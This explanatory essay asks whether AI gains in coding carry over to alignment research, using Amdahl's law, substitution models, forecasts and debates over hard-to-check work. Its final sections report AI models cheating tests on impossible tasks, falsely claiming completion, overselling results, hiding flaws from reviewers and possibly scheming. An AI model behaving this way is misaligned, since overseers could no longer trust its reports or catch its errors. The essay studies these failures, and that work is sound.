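# Do AI gains in coding and machine-learning engineering carry over to alignment research?

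## Coding skill, research skill and alignment work

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and how to check whether they do. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train a model, usually a language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, observe how it behaves, change something in the training and look again. Capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable, for instance through better training methods or more efficient models, works in a similar way. Both kinds of researcher spend much of their time writing software and running machine-learning experiments, and AI systems have become very good at these tasks. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the programming agent Claude Code now produces almost all of the research code there.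 At the start of 2025, people still wrote most of it by hand.

It is much less clear how much this speeds up alignment research as a whole. A researcher also has to pick a question worth answering, devise an experiment that could answer it and judge what the result means. These skills are called research judgement, or research taste, and they may or may not improve along with coding skill. Some people who know the work well think AI helps alignment research less than the coding figures suggest, while others think it helps more.

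### One alignment project from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to test whether fine-tuning a model on conversations in which an assistant admits its mistakes makes the model more honest. Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller set of examples.

The team first has to turn this into a question. A model that repeats a common misconception from its training text is wrong but not dishonest, while one that gives the right answer to one user and the wrong answer to another, who plainly hopes for it, is closer to lying. The team has to decide which of these it cares about, whether the method could plausibly change it, and whether the project deserves the next two months more than another project does. It has no settled view to rely on for the last decision, since Leike told Daniel Filan in the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that experts disagreed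 a good deal about which directions in alignment were the most promising.

The team then has to design the experiment. One workable test is to ask the model a factual question plainly, ask it again in a conversation where the user clearly wants the wrong answer, and count how often the second reply contradicts the first. To tell whether the method made the difference or any further training would have done the same, the team needs to compare the model with a second one that got the same amount of extra training on conversations without admissions of error. The test questions also have to look unlike the training conversations, because otherwise the model may have learned only a format.

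Then somebody writes scripts to prepare the conversations, run the fine-tuning, ask both models several thousand questions, sort the replies and draw the graphs. Running the experiment means starting jobs on a cluster of processors, noticing when a job crashes, and repeating it all with different random starting points so that a chance result isn't mistaken for a real effect.

If the rate of contradictions falls from 30% to 12%, the model may have improved, but it may also have become so vague that its replies no longer contradict anything, or started refusing the awkward questions. It may also behave differently because something in the set-up reveals that it is being tested. This last possibility is a practical worry for developers. Leike reports that Anthropic removed a dataset after finding that it had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of evaluations. Somebody has to read the transcripts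 to tell these explanations apart.

The last step is to decide what the result implies for a stronger model, perhaps one whose statements the team can no longer check. The experiment does not answer this directly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it takes misaligned actions. This is the evidence researchers would most like to have, so they have to rely on indirect evidence instead.

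Of these six steps, writing the code and running it are software work. Reading the result is partly software work, since a program can compute the rates and error bars, but the argument over what a vague reply means happens outside the program. Design is also mixed, because building the comparison model is engineering but realising that the study needs one is not. Choosing the question and deciding what the answer implies involve hardly any software.

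AI also helps with parts of alignment research other than coding. Leike says Claude can run standard workflows, such as evaluations and fine-tuning, mostly by itself, and does most of the transcript reading. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, it has also passed his team's interview on research brainstorming. That result is relevant to whether Claude can choose good research questions, but passing an interview doesn't show that it could do so over a year of work.

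Writing the software also requires judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI agent tries to provoke bad behaviour from a model. The agent has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the situation, how to interpret what happened and how to present it. The honesty project involves smaller judgements of this kind. Its script for sorting replies needs a rule for answers like "I'm not certain, but you're probably right", and whoever writes that rule partly decides what the study means by honesty.

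### Crisp and fuzzy tasks, and some other terms

Much of the later discussion relies on a distinction Leike drew in 2024 between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues describe a crisp task as one whose success people can verify and on which experts reliably agree. Writing code for an experiment is an example, at least when the code must pass tests. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria of success, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well. The two are ends of a spectrum. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though hardly anyone could write down a rule for doing so. People make systematic errors in judging other fuzzy tasks, and Bowkis and colleagues base their case against automated alignment research on these tasks.

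They also hold that alignment research contains more fuzzy work than capabilities research does. Someone who wants a more able model can train it, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat, and the score is close to the thing they want. An alignment researcher also has a score, but must then argue from it to something else. This seems right for the typical case, but less obviously so for every kind of capabilities research, since a benchmark score can also mislead about how useful a model will be. It also leaves open how much of an alignment researcher's week the fuzzy work takes up.

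A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what one wants to know. For example, the number of contradictory replies a model gives is a proxy for its honesty. A model's score on programming problems can likewise serve as a proxy for how useful it will be to a research team, and most of the disagreement in this subject is about how good a proxy it is.

Speedup is the time a piece of work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If the code for the honesty test takes six days by hand and two days with an AI assistant, the speedup is 3. A value below 1 means the work took longer with AI. Speedup applies only to the work that was timed, so a speedup of 3 on the code does not mean the whole project goes three times as fast. Speedup also does not measure the quality of the work.

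Transfer is the extent to which a gain on one kind of work brings a gain on another. It would occur if, for example, a model that improved at programming also got better at noticing that the experiment lacked a comparison model. If AI only wrote the code faster, the honesty project would still end sooner because coding is part of it, but that wouldn't be transfer.

An outcome-gradable problem is a research problem whose solutions a program can score automatically. The term comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic gave AI agents an alignment problem to work on by themselves. In that problem, a small, weak model supplies the training labels for a larger, stronger one, a small-scale analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score, called "performance gap recovered", is 0 if the strong model does no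 better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

Wen and colleagues say that most of today's alignment research is not outcome-gradable. Leike, a co-author, takes a broader view in *Alignment is not solved*, which lists several areas where researchers have made progress measurable. One is the alignment of the models Anthropic releases, which his team scores by having one AI agent try to draw bad behaviour out of a model while another model judges the transcript. He calls this method the best measure available but very imperfect, so the two statements are closer than they look. A team can nearly always attach a number to an alignment question, as the honesty project does. But the problem is outcome-gradable in a useful sense only if people would accept that number as the answer, and whether to accept it is itself a fuzzy judgement.

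### The plans to automate alignment research

Transfer matters because AI companies have planned for years to hand alignment research to AI. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu when he worked there, set the goal of training models so well aligned that they could take over almost all of the cognitive labour, while people moved from producing research to reviewing it. The plan depended on their stated belief that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with AI assistance. They acknowledged that the least capable model able to help might already be too dangerous to use without better alignment, in which case the plan would achieve little. They did not think the models of 2022 were capable enough to be useful research assistants.

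OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. The team had four years to solve the alignment of AI systems much smarter than people, with 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured so far. It planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it at great scale on the remaining problems. It would train the system partly by using AI to help evaluate hard tasks, search automatically for bad behaviour, and test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

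That same month, Leike told Filan that he sorted the work into two groups. One resembled ordinary machine-learning engineering: implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results. The other held all other tasks, from "which experiment would improve our ways of overseeing AI?" to "we have just finished a paper, so what now?" He expected general progress in machine learning to automate the engineering, and he saw an alignment team's job as automating the rest. He wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because only then would research output grow ten, a hundred or a thousand times; the tasks left to people slow down everything else.

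Filan objected that working out what an aligned AI requires is a large part of the difficulty, and that deciding what to do next depends on seeing the whole picture. Leike replied that the system would not need to hold a four-year goal. A person could put the broader aims into its instructions and judge whether each suggestion looked better than the directions they would have thought of themselves. This is a more practical form of the 2022 belief, and it is limited by the person's ability to recognise a good direction on sight.

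By 2026 Leike was pursuing much the same aim at Anthropic and thought it was close. However, the published evidence of progress comes mostly from the work he classed as engineering. The best-known graph of AI progress, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows the length of the tasks, largely in software, that models can complete. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an overview of the field on the blog Windows on Theory, ranks it ahead of company revenue as the place where exponential improvement is easiest to see. One reason for the emphasis on code is that a program can test ten thousand pieces of software overnight and count the passes, which no program can do for ten thousand choices of research question.

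### Overstated or understated

Coding scores may overstate how much AI helps with alignment research. Code is easier to check than the rest of the work, so developers can more easily train and score their models on it. But a study's value depends on choosing what to test and what to believe afterwards, and those decisions are harder to check. A team that gets its code in an afternoon still has to make them, and its AI assistant's work may need more checking there. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He finds this mostly on larger and harder tasks, and on those that are neither plain software engineering nor easy to check by program. This is one researcher's experience and not a measurement, but if it is typical, coding scores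 would come from the conditions in which the models behave best.

Leike makes the clearest case on the other side. He says decisions that call for taste take up only a very small fraction of the time he and his colleagues spend on alignment research, so automating the engineering would let them do far more even if AI never acquired taste. He concedes that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, and that his colleagues made little progress on such tasks despite working on them for a good part of 2025. But he expects quantity to make up for some of the lack of taste. Models could try many things that a person with better taste would skip, and people could then keep the interesting findings and have the models replicate them many times. Wen and colleagues add that Anthropic has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. If so, automated engineering would lead to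 studies that nobody would otherwise have run, and a comparison of hours spent on existing tasks would leave them out.

The point about time supports only the claim that a coding speedup carries over to research nearly in full. For AI to help more than the coding figures suggest, it must also do useful work in the other steps or make new studies possible, and Leike claims some of each. The weakest part of his argument is the inference from how long work takes to how much it matters. In 2023 he described the non-engineering work as highly leveraged, which it can be even if it takes very little time. For example, a team that settles on the wrong definition of honesty in one morning may waste the next two months.

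If coding measures overstate how much AI helps alignment research, we would expect researchers to finish their code several times faster while their studies still take nearly as long from question to conclusion. Successive models would improve on programming tests but stay about level on tests of choosing the better of two research ideas or finding the flaw in an experiment. When agents work on problems without a score, experts who read the results closely would often reject them.

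The opposite view would gain support if whole studies sped up at least as much as coding does, or if scores on research judgement rose in step with coding scores. It would also gain support if the methods that agents find on an outcome-gradable alignment problem still worked on models and data not used in the scoring. A rise in the number of alignment papers would not distinguish the two views, since a team that codes faster can also reach a wrong answer sooner.

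## Models of how a coding speedup spreads through a research project

A coding speedup shortens a whole project more when coding is a larger share of the work, and when the team can use the faster coding to avoid some of the other work. Simple models of both effects make it easier to see what people disagree about.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes one unit of time without AI, and engineering (writing code and running experiments) takes up a fraction p of it. AI makes the engineering s times faster and leaves everything else as it was. The engineering now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new gives

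speedup of the project = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run on several of them at once. This limit is now called Amdahl's law.

If engineering makes up 40% of a project (p = 0.4) and AI makes that part 10 times faster (s = 10), the whole project becomes 1/(0.6 + 0.04) = 1.56 times faster. Both figures are assumptions, and the second is generous, since trials with working developers have mostly found much smaller gains. A 100-day project would take 64 days, 60 of them spent on work that AI did not speed up. If engineering makes up 80% of the project, the speedup is 1/(0.2 + 0.08) = 3.57.

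Someone also has to check what the AI wrote. If checking takes 10% of the project's original time, the speedup falls to 1/(0.6 + 0.04 + 0.1) = 1.35 in the first case and to 2.63 in the second. In the first case, the gain disappears once checking takes 36 of the original 100 days, nearly as long as the team used to spend on the code. Few teams would check ordinary software that heavily, though they might if a hidden bug could reverse a paper's conclusion.

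The law also caps the total speedup. If engineering takes 40% of the project, even instantaneous coding makes the project only 1/0.6 = 1.67 times faster. A model that speeds up coding 20 times instead of 10 raises the project's speedup from 1.56 to 1.61, and speeding up the other 60 days by just 7% would raise it more. Even a perfect measure of coding can therefore be a poor guide to research speed, because once coding is several times faster, further gains barely shorten the project.

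The same arithmetic appears in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which models AI systems that speed up AI research. In one case, a system needs two algorithms whose computing requirements add up, and AI helps to improve only one. Overall efficiency rises quickly at first, then stalls as the other algorithm comes to account for nearly all the computation. The paper calls this a growth spurt. An alignment team that automates its engineering could have a similar spurt.

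The fraction p may change, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides AI research into a continuum of tasks, each either human-only or automatable. In those terms, once AI does the automatable tasks quickly, a new model's ability to do tasks that previously required people matters much more than further speedups on tasks AI could already do.

### How much of alignment research is engineering?

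Nobody seems to have published measurements of how alignment researchers divide their time among tasks. Jan Wehner, who has forecast how AI will affect ten areas of AI research, suggests interviewing researchers about this, but had done only one pilot interview when he wrote.

The closest thing to a figure is one safety researcher's estimate of their own speedup, which they later revised. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, the researcher claimed that better tooling alone could make their work 3 to 5 times faster. In a later update, they stood by that figure for the work they had been doing then, but expected 6 to 12 months of tooling progress to make the current stage of the same agenda only 1.5 to 2 times faster. They had moved from toy models to real ones. With toy models, they implemented small variants of an algorithm, ran sweeps that took less than an hour,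 and read fairly concrete metrics. With real models, they had to think hard about which variants made sense, wait more than three hours for a job, and interpret less clear results.

Under Amdahl's law, a project can go S times faster only if AI speeds up at least 1 − 1/S of the work. These estimates therefore roughly imply that AI tools must affect at least 67% to 80% of the time for a speedup of 3 to 5, but only 33% to 50% for a speedup of 1.5 to 2. The estimates are one person's guesses, and better agents may have made them outdated, but they suggest that the share of time spent on engineering can halve within a single agenda as the work gets closer to real systems.

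Leike's estimate is very different. If decisions that call for taste took 5% of a team's time and AI made everything else ten times faster, the team would work 1/(0.05 + 0.095) = 6.9 times faster. Part of the difference may come from what each of them counts. An afternoon spent puzzling over an ambiguous metric, for example, doesn't fit clearly under either taste or engineering.

### Can cheap experiments replace thought?

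Amdahl's law assumes that every finding needs the same amount of code and thought as before. A team that can produce code with very little effort might work differently. In the honesty project, the team could spend two weeks arguing over which definition of honesty to test, or it could build tests for six definitions and see which scores change with the training. The second approach needs far more code and perhaps less deliberation. Leike expects this kind of quantity to make up for some of the missing taste.

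Economists often describe such trade-offs with a Cobb-Douglas function. Here it would be

output = E^0.4 × T^0.6,

where E is the amount of engineering the team does and T the amount of thought. The exponent 0.4 says that 1% more engineering yields about 0.4% more output. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard result that justifies taking the exponent from the budget: if a team divides its spending as well as it can, the exponent of each input equals that input's share of the spending. If an hour costs the same whatever the researcher does with it, the share of spending is also the share of time.

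If engineering becomes ten times as productive, output for the same hours rises by a factor of 10^0.4 = 2.51, compared with 1.56 under Amdahl's law. A project that took 100 days now takes about 40. The team spends 16 of those days on engineering, enough to run four times as many experiments as before, and 24 on thought, down from 60. Each experiment therefore gets about a tenth as much thought as before.

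The two formulas differ only in the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another. σ is 0 when the inputs are used in fixed proportions and 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case. If engineering took 40% of the original time and becomes ten times faster, the project's speedup for any other σ is (0.4 × 10^(σ−1) + 0.6)^(1/(σ−1)).

| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup of the project | Speedup if engineering took no time | Share of time spent on engineering afterwards |
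|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.56 | 1.67 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 2.78 | 17% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.51 | no limit | 40% |
| 2 | 4.60 | no limit | 87% |

Two people could therefore agree on how much time engineering takes and how much faster AI makes it, and still expect gains that differ by a factor of three, because they disagree about how easily experiments can replace thought. This disagreement is the crux of whether coding scores overstate AI's help. Under the formula, however easily experiments replace thought, the project cannot speed up by more than the factor of ten that engineering gained, so substitution alone cannot make coding figures understate the help.

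The last column suggests a way to test how well cheap code substitutes for thought. If it substitutes poorly, researchers should end up spending very little of their time on engineering. If it substitutes well, they should spend at least as much time on engineering as before, because they run so many more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI appears to be buying much more engineering as it gets cheaper, but the share may have started out tiny, and some of the agents' code replaces code that employees used to write.

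There are few direct estimates of how well researchers and experimental computing power substitute for each other. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure this using changes in the relative prices of the two was inconclusive. They say that companies would ideally give teams randomly varied amounts of each. An easier option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The lead of an alignment team could answer the same question about engineers and senior researchers, though the answer would still be a guess.

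There are reasons to expect weaker substitution in alignment than in capabilities research. An experiment can replace thought only where its result settles a question the researcher would otherwise have to work out. Alignment experiments measure proxies, as Bowkis and colleagues stress, so somebody still has to decide what each result is evidence of. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* attributes to Greenblatt and his co-author Stastny the view that an AI good at alignment research must be broadly aligned, good at AI research and development, and good at "messy conceptual things". If it needs all three, strength in one won't make up for weakness in another.

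How well extra experiments can substitute for reasoning probably varies a lot within a project. Trying fifty training settings is a good replacement for working out which one will be best, but running fifty more honesty tests would not settle whether a vague reply is dishonest.

### Soares's argument from serial time

Amdahl's law is about hours of work, but some work also has to happen in sequence, and then adding workers doesn't help. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, applies this point to alignment in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He objects to researchers who justify work that advances capabilities on the grounds that it advances alignment even more.

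He supposes that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year chunks, so 180 people could finish them in five years. If only a tenth of the people did the job correctly, and only half the time, 1,800 people could finish them in ten years. The other 100 person-years fall into four chunks that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work, because nobody can finish a 25-year chunk in 24 years.

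Now suppose AI agents do all the parallel work, with no human time needed. Human work falls from 1,000 person-years to 100, a speedup of ten. The calendar time doesn't change, because four people working side by side still need 25 years to do the remaining work.

Soares made up the figures, and he says his real picture is more complicated. His hand-picked examples of research that resists hurrying are Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. He also suggests that fields often advance only when a new generation grows up with an imperfect framework and finds a way past it. A commenter on the post noted that all its examples were theoretical or mathematical work, which is unusually serial, whereas engineering speeds up a great deal when more people join, as it does in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody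 knows what solving it would involve even in principle, but that many engineers could help once someone works that out.

Soares classes much of today's work as fairly parallel. His clearest example is large numbers of people studying how an artificial mind behaves, and he says alignment work is more parallel the closer it is to observing modern systems. He could therefore accept that coding agents greatly speed up experiments like those Leike's team runs and still hold that alignment is no closer to being solved. He and Leike disagree mostly about which research alignment needs. Another commenter suggested that a practical craft of alignment might be good enough for the next generation of models, which could then help align the generation after. In that case, the 25-year chunks may never be needed. The commenter admitted that this works only while alignment stays ahead of capabilities.

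The toy model also measures serial time in human years. If AI could do the conceptual work five times faster than people, a 25-year stretch of it would take five years. But that would require gains in coding to carry over to conceptual work, which coding scores measure least.

Soares has argued separately that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in a quarter of the time, because each talented newcomer pushes in a new direction. Copies of one AI model might do better because one person can set them all to work on a single agenda, but if that agenda is wrong, all their work is wasted.

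People can also become a serial step in otherwise parallel work. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* discusses a model in which a cautious group of developers gets 10 to 1,000 times more researcher hours by running many controllable AI systems. It warns that if the methods depend on human supervision, the supervisors' speed or small number could sharply limit the gain. In Amdahl's terms, supervision is part of the work that AI doesn't speed up, and it grows with the number of agents unless AI can do some of it.

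### Wehner's forecast for ten research areas

Wehner asked which areas of AI research would speed up tenfold first, making ten years' progress in one year with AI's help. He did not try to forecast dates. The order matters because if capabilities research speeds up years before alignment research, powerful systems will arrive while the methods for aligning them are still immature.

He compared five safety areas with five capabilities areas. The safety areas are interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment theory, scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to judge), AI control (keeping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned) and tests for dangerous capabilities. Because it includes those tests, this group is somewhat wider than alignment research as the term is used here. The capabilities areas are pre-training (the first and largest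 stage of a model's training), post-training (which shapes the model afterwards), data generation, agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model act over many steps) and training efficiency.

Wehner scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means that AI can speed the area up more easily. The factors are how short the tasks are, how far the work is engineering rather than insight, how much data exists to train AI on, how clear the feedback is, how far progress depends on labour rather than computing power, how little damage a scheming AI (one that secretly works against its developers) could do, and how much companies want to automate the area. The weights are in brackets. The last column is recalculated from Wehner's scores without the labour factor.

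| Area | Short tasks (1.0) | Engineering (1.5) | Data (0.2) | Feedback (2.5) | Labour (2.5) | Scheming (0.4) | Incentive (0.5) | Wehner's result | Without labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 7.62 | 4.56 | 4.88 | 3.88 | 7.88 | 2.00 | 3.88 | 5.53 | 4.57 |
| Alignment theory | 2.12 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 1.38 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 1.88 | 4.04 | 1.60 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.00 | 5.00 | 2.25 | 3.88 | 6.75 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.76 | 3.94 |
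| AI control | 6.25 | 6.06 | 2.00 | 4.38 | 8.12 | 1.00 | 4.62 | 5.78 | 4.82 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 7.62 | 7.56 | 4.12 | 3.62 | 7.62 | 1.00 | 5.38 | 5.93 | 5.23 |
| Pre-training | 3.12 | 6.12 | 7.75 | 7.50 | 2.12 | 9.00 | 9.38 | 5.37 | 6.70 |
| Post-training | 5.00 | 6.75 | 7.00 | 7.38 | 4.38 | 7.00 | 9.38 | 6.21 | 6.96 |
| Data generation | 6.12 | 8.86 | 6.38 | 6.00 | 3.88 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 6.22 | 7.18 |
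| Agent scaffolding | 7.50 | 7.50 | 5.88 | 7.50 | 6.62 | 9.00 | 8.75 | 7.35 | 7.65 |
| Training efficiency | 6.12 | 6.23 | 7.00 | 9.12 | 5.25 | 9.00 | 9.12 | 7.09 | 7.84 |

The result is a weighted average. For alignment theory, the products of score and weight add up to 2.12 + 2.25 + 0.60 + 3.45 + 25.00 + 0.40 + 0.94 = 34.76. Dividing by the total weight of 8.6 gives 4.04, the lowest result in the table.

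The safety areas average 5.21 and the capabilities areas 6.45. Wehner concludes that most capabilities research will reach the tenfold speedup first. The exception is pre-training, which scores below interpretability, AI control and dangerous-capability tests because its progress depends heavily on computing power.

The gap of 1.24 between safety and capabilities depends heavily on two factors, labour and feedback. Without the labour factor, safety falls to about 4.0 and capabilities rise to about 7.3, so the labour factor keeps safety close. Safety would match capabilities only if the labour factor's weight rose from 2.5 to about 5.4. Removing only the feedback factor nearly closes the gap, with safety at 5.9 and capabilities at 6.0. So Wehner's forecast depends mostly on whether clear feedback matters more than a shortage of computing power.

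Adding these two factors is also questionable, because feedback affects whether AI can do the work at all, while the labour factor affects how much progress would follow if it could. Alignment theory gets 25 of its 34.76 points because theorists need hardly any computing power, but that helps little if AI can't do the theory. Multiplying the factors would put alignment theory much further behind.

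The scores are subjective, as Wehner says. He spent about a week on the forecast, skimming papers, reading AI-generated reports on daily work in each area and making his own ratings. He then averaged these with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving his own a weight of five to their three. The second decimal place in the table comes from this averaging and doesn't reflect real precision. He also left out how far work can run in parallel, where it has to wait for people, and what happens when researchers move between fields.

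One of the most heavily weighted scores may change over time. A commenter argued that feedback in capabilities research will get slower as models improve, because testing whether an AI can do a week's work takes a long time. Safety researchers already rely on shorter proxies, because they have never been able to run the natural long test of giving an AI enough power to take over and seeing whether it does. The commenter made exceptions for training efficiency, where capability stays constant, and pre-training, where how well the model predicts text is a good proxy. If this is right, Wehner's gap should narrow for post-training and agent scaffolding.

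### Models that treat safety research separately

Most formal models of automated research treat AI research as a single activity. Cunningham and colleagues come close to dividing it by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the wider economy. They think AI progress could plausibly accelerate on tasks that are easy to verify without accelerating as much on others, though the gains might eventually spill over. However, their equations don't represent alignment research separately. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) compares safety and capabilities research directly, though without a formal model, and suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour.

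In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses separate equations for capabilities and alignment research to study whether a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI development. The model starts when AI fully automates software engineering. In the numerical scenario, capabilities research becomes ten times faster for the same computing power by the time AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. Computing power also grows eightfold, and research speed rises with its square root, so capabilities research becomes about 28 times faster overall.

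Safety research gets no such boost in that scenario. Its yield depends on the share of computing power it receives, so at a constant share it builds protection at the same rate in month 18 as in month 1. The yield already includes any help the automated coder gives at the start, but later improvements in the models don't raise it. Gan assumes zero further transfer for this scenario and doesn't present it as a finding. The general model lets the yield vary with capability.

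The scenario does show how much depends on the productivity of safety research. Without protection, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the regulator's limit, so safety research would have to halve the risk nearly six times. With all computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and all of them take at least 17.2 months. The regulator allows 30 months for development, so both promises can be kept only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes. As Gan says, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces risk, and the starting risk comes from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

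Safety and capabilities research are also harder to separate in practice than in equations. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that outsiders would struggle to tell them apart and that legitimate safety research can advance capabilities. Gan starts from a company that puts 50% of its computing power into capabilities research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and asks where extra computing power for safety should come from. In the cases Gan tests, a regulator loses little by fixing the shares before knowing how safety research works, unless safety work also speeds up capabilities. If AI makes that kind of safety work faster, some of the gain goes to the capabilities that safety research needs to keep up with.

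## Arguments about work that is hard to check

The formulas above count findings and assume that a team can tell sound ones from unsound ones. If it can't, faster coding gives it more results to misjudge. Some researchers argue that this problem is far more common in alignment work than in capabilities work, and that handing alignment work to AI will make errors harder to catch. Others reply that skill learned on work that is easy to check carries over to work that isn't, or that people can check more than the first group thinks.

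### From proxies to a verdict on safety

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which a developer builds a series of agents, each more capable than the one before. People and many copies of the current agent, Agent N, work out how to align its successor, Agent N+1. They end with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely Agent N+1 is to be scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. People do a smaller share of the research each time.

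Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents are not scheming, the team could end up with an assessment that looks convincing but is badly wrong. They set aside the possibilities that the plan fails because an agent sabotages the research or because nobody finds a way to align the successor.

They argue that there is no safe way to test a very capable agent directly, so researchers measure proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes that read a model's internal activity. Someone then has to decide what the proxies show about the agent in real use. In the honesty project, this means deciding whether a fall in contradictory replies from 30% to 12% shows that a stronger model trained the same way will be honest when we can't check it. That decision is a fuzzy task, and Bowkis and colleagues also call it hard to supervise, meaning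 that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. If they are right, an agent that learns from human approval will learn the same flaws, and reviewers who share them will pass its work.

The first two premises need little evidence. Hardly anyone would test a powerful agent by letting it loose, and the dispute over vague replies shows on a small scale how much room a proxy leaves for argument. The premise about systematic error is empirical, and Bowkis and colleagues support it indirectly, by pointing to the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. This suggests that experts can be wrong together for decades, but Bowkis and colleagues cite no measurement of how often alignment researchers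 misread an honesty test.

Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues say that this kind of correction works less well where hypotheses are hard to verify, as in psychology, and that alignment lacks the safe feedback such correction needs. Their colleague Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes what is missing as tasks on which one can try something, observe the outcome and adjust without danger. A capabilities team that misjudges a training method loses a training run, whereas an alignment team that misjudges Agent N+1 may learn of its mistake only after deploying a misaligned agent.

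This contrast is sharpest for agents that could do serious harm. With today's models, researchers can learn from failures. Bowkis and colleagues accept that current misalignment is often easy to catch, because models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. They worry that methods people have corrected on weak models may stop working on strong ones.

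### Are AI errors harder to spot than human errors?

Human research also contains errors that reviewers miss. If AI-written research were only as unreliable as human research, a team would lose nothing by getting more of it faster. Bowkis and colleagues therefore also have to argue that errors in AI-written research get past review more often, and they give several reasons.

One argument concerns optimisation pressure. A developer who trains an agent on human feedback rewards work that looks right to the judges, so the errors that remain are those the judges don't notice. Suppose an agent produces 100 studies, of which 80 are sound, 15 have flaws that reviewers notice and 5 have flaws that they miss. The reviewers reject the 15, so 5 of the 85 studies they accept are wrong, or about 6%. The developer then trains the agent on these verdicts until the reviewers reject nothing. Of the next 100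 studies, 5 are wrong if the agent has learned to do the 15 flawed studies properly, and 20 are wrong if it has learned to hide their flaws. The reviewers find no faults in either case, but in the second, training has made the accepted studies less reliable. Real training may well do some of both, and the argument depends on the proportions.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can tell that it is a test. An agent's writing style could also give a test away, because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues. Stronger agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

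Volume makes these problems worse, since reviewers with more to read will read faster. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents will eventually design the scores as well as try to raise them. So far people have designed the scores, such as the "performance gap recovered" in the weak-to-strong work. A flaw in an agent-designed score would affect every study that used it.

The direct evidence concerns how often models cheat, which is only part of what the argument needs. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. The evaluators knew that the tasks were impossible, so they could recognise a false claim immediately. These high rates show that models will fake success under pressure, but not how often a reviewer who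 didn't know a task was impossible would believe a false claim.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, going only on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, has the impression that models are getting better at making work look good faster than they are getting better at doing it, especially where the work is hard to check. Runs that cheated could look better while accomplishing less. When he had a second copy of the model review the work, it gave a reasonable picture in simple cases. In harder ones, the first copy's write-up sometimes convinced it that the work had succeeded when it hadn't, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating.

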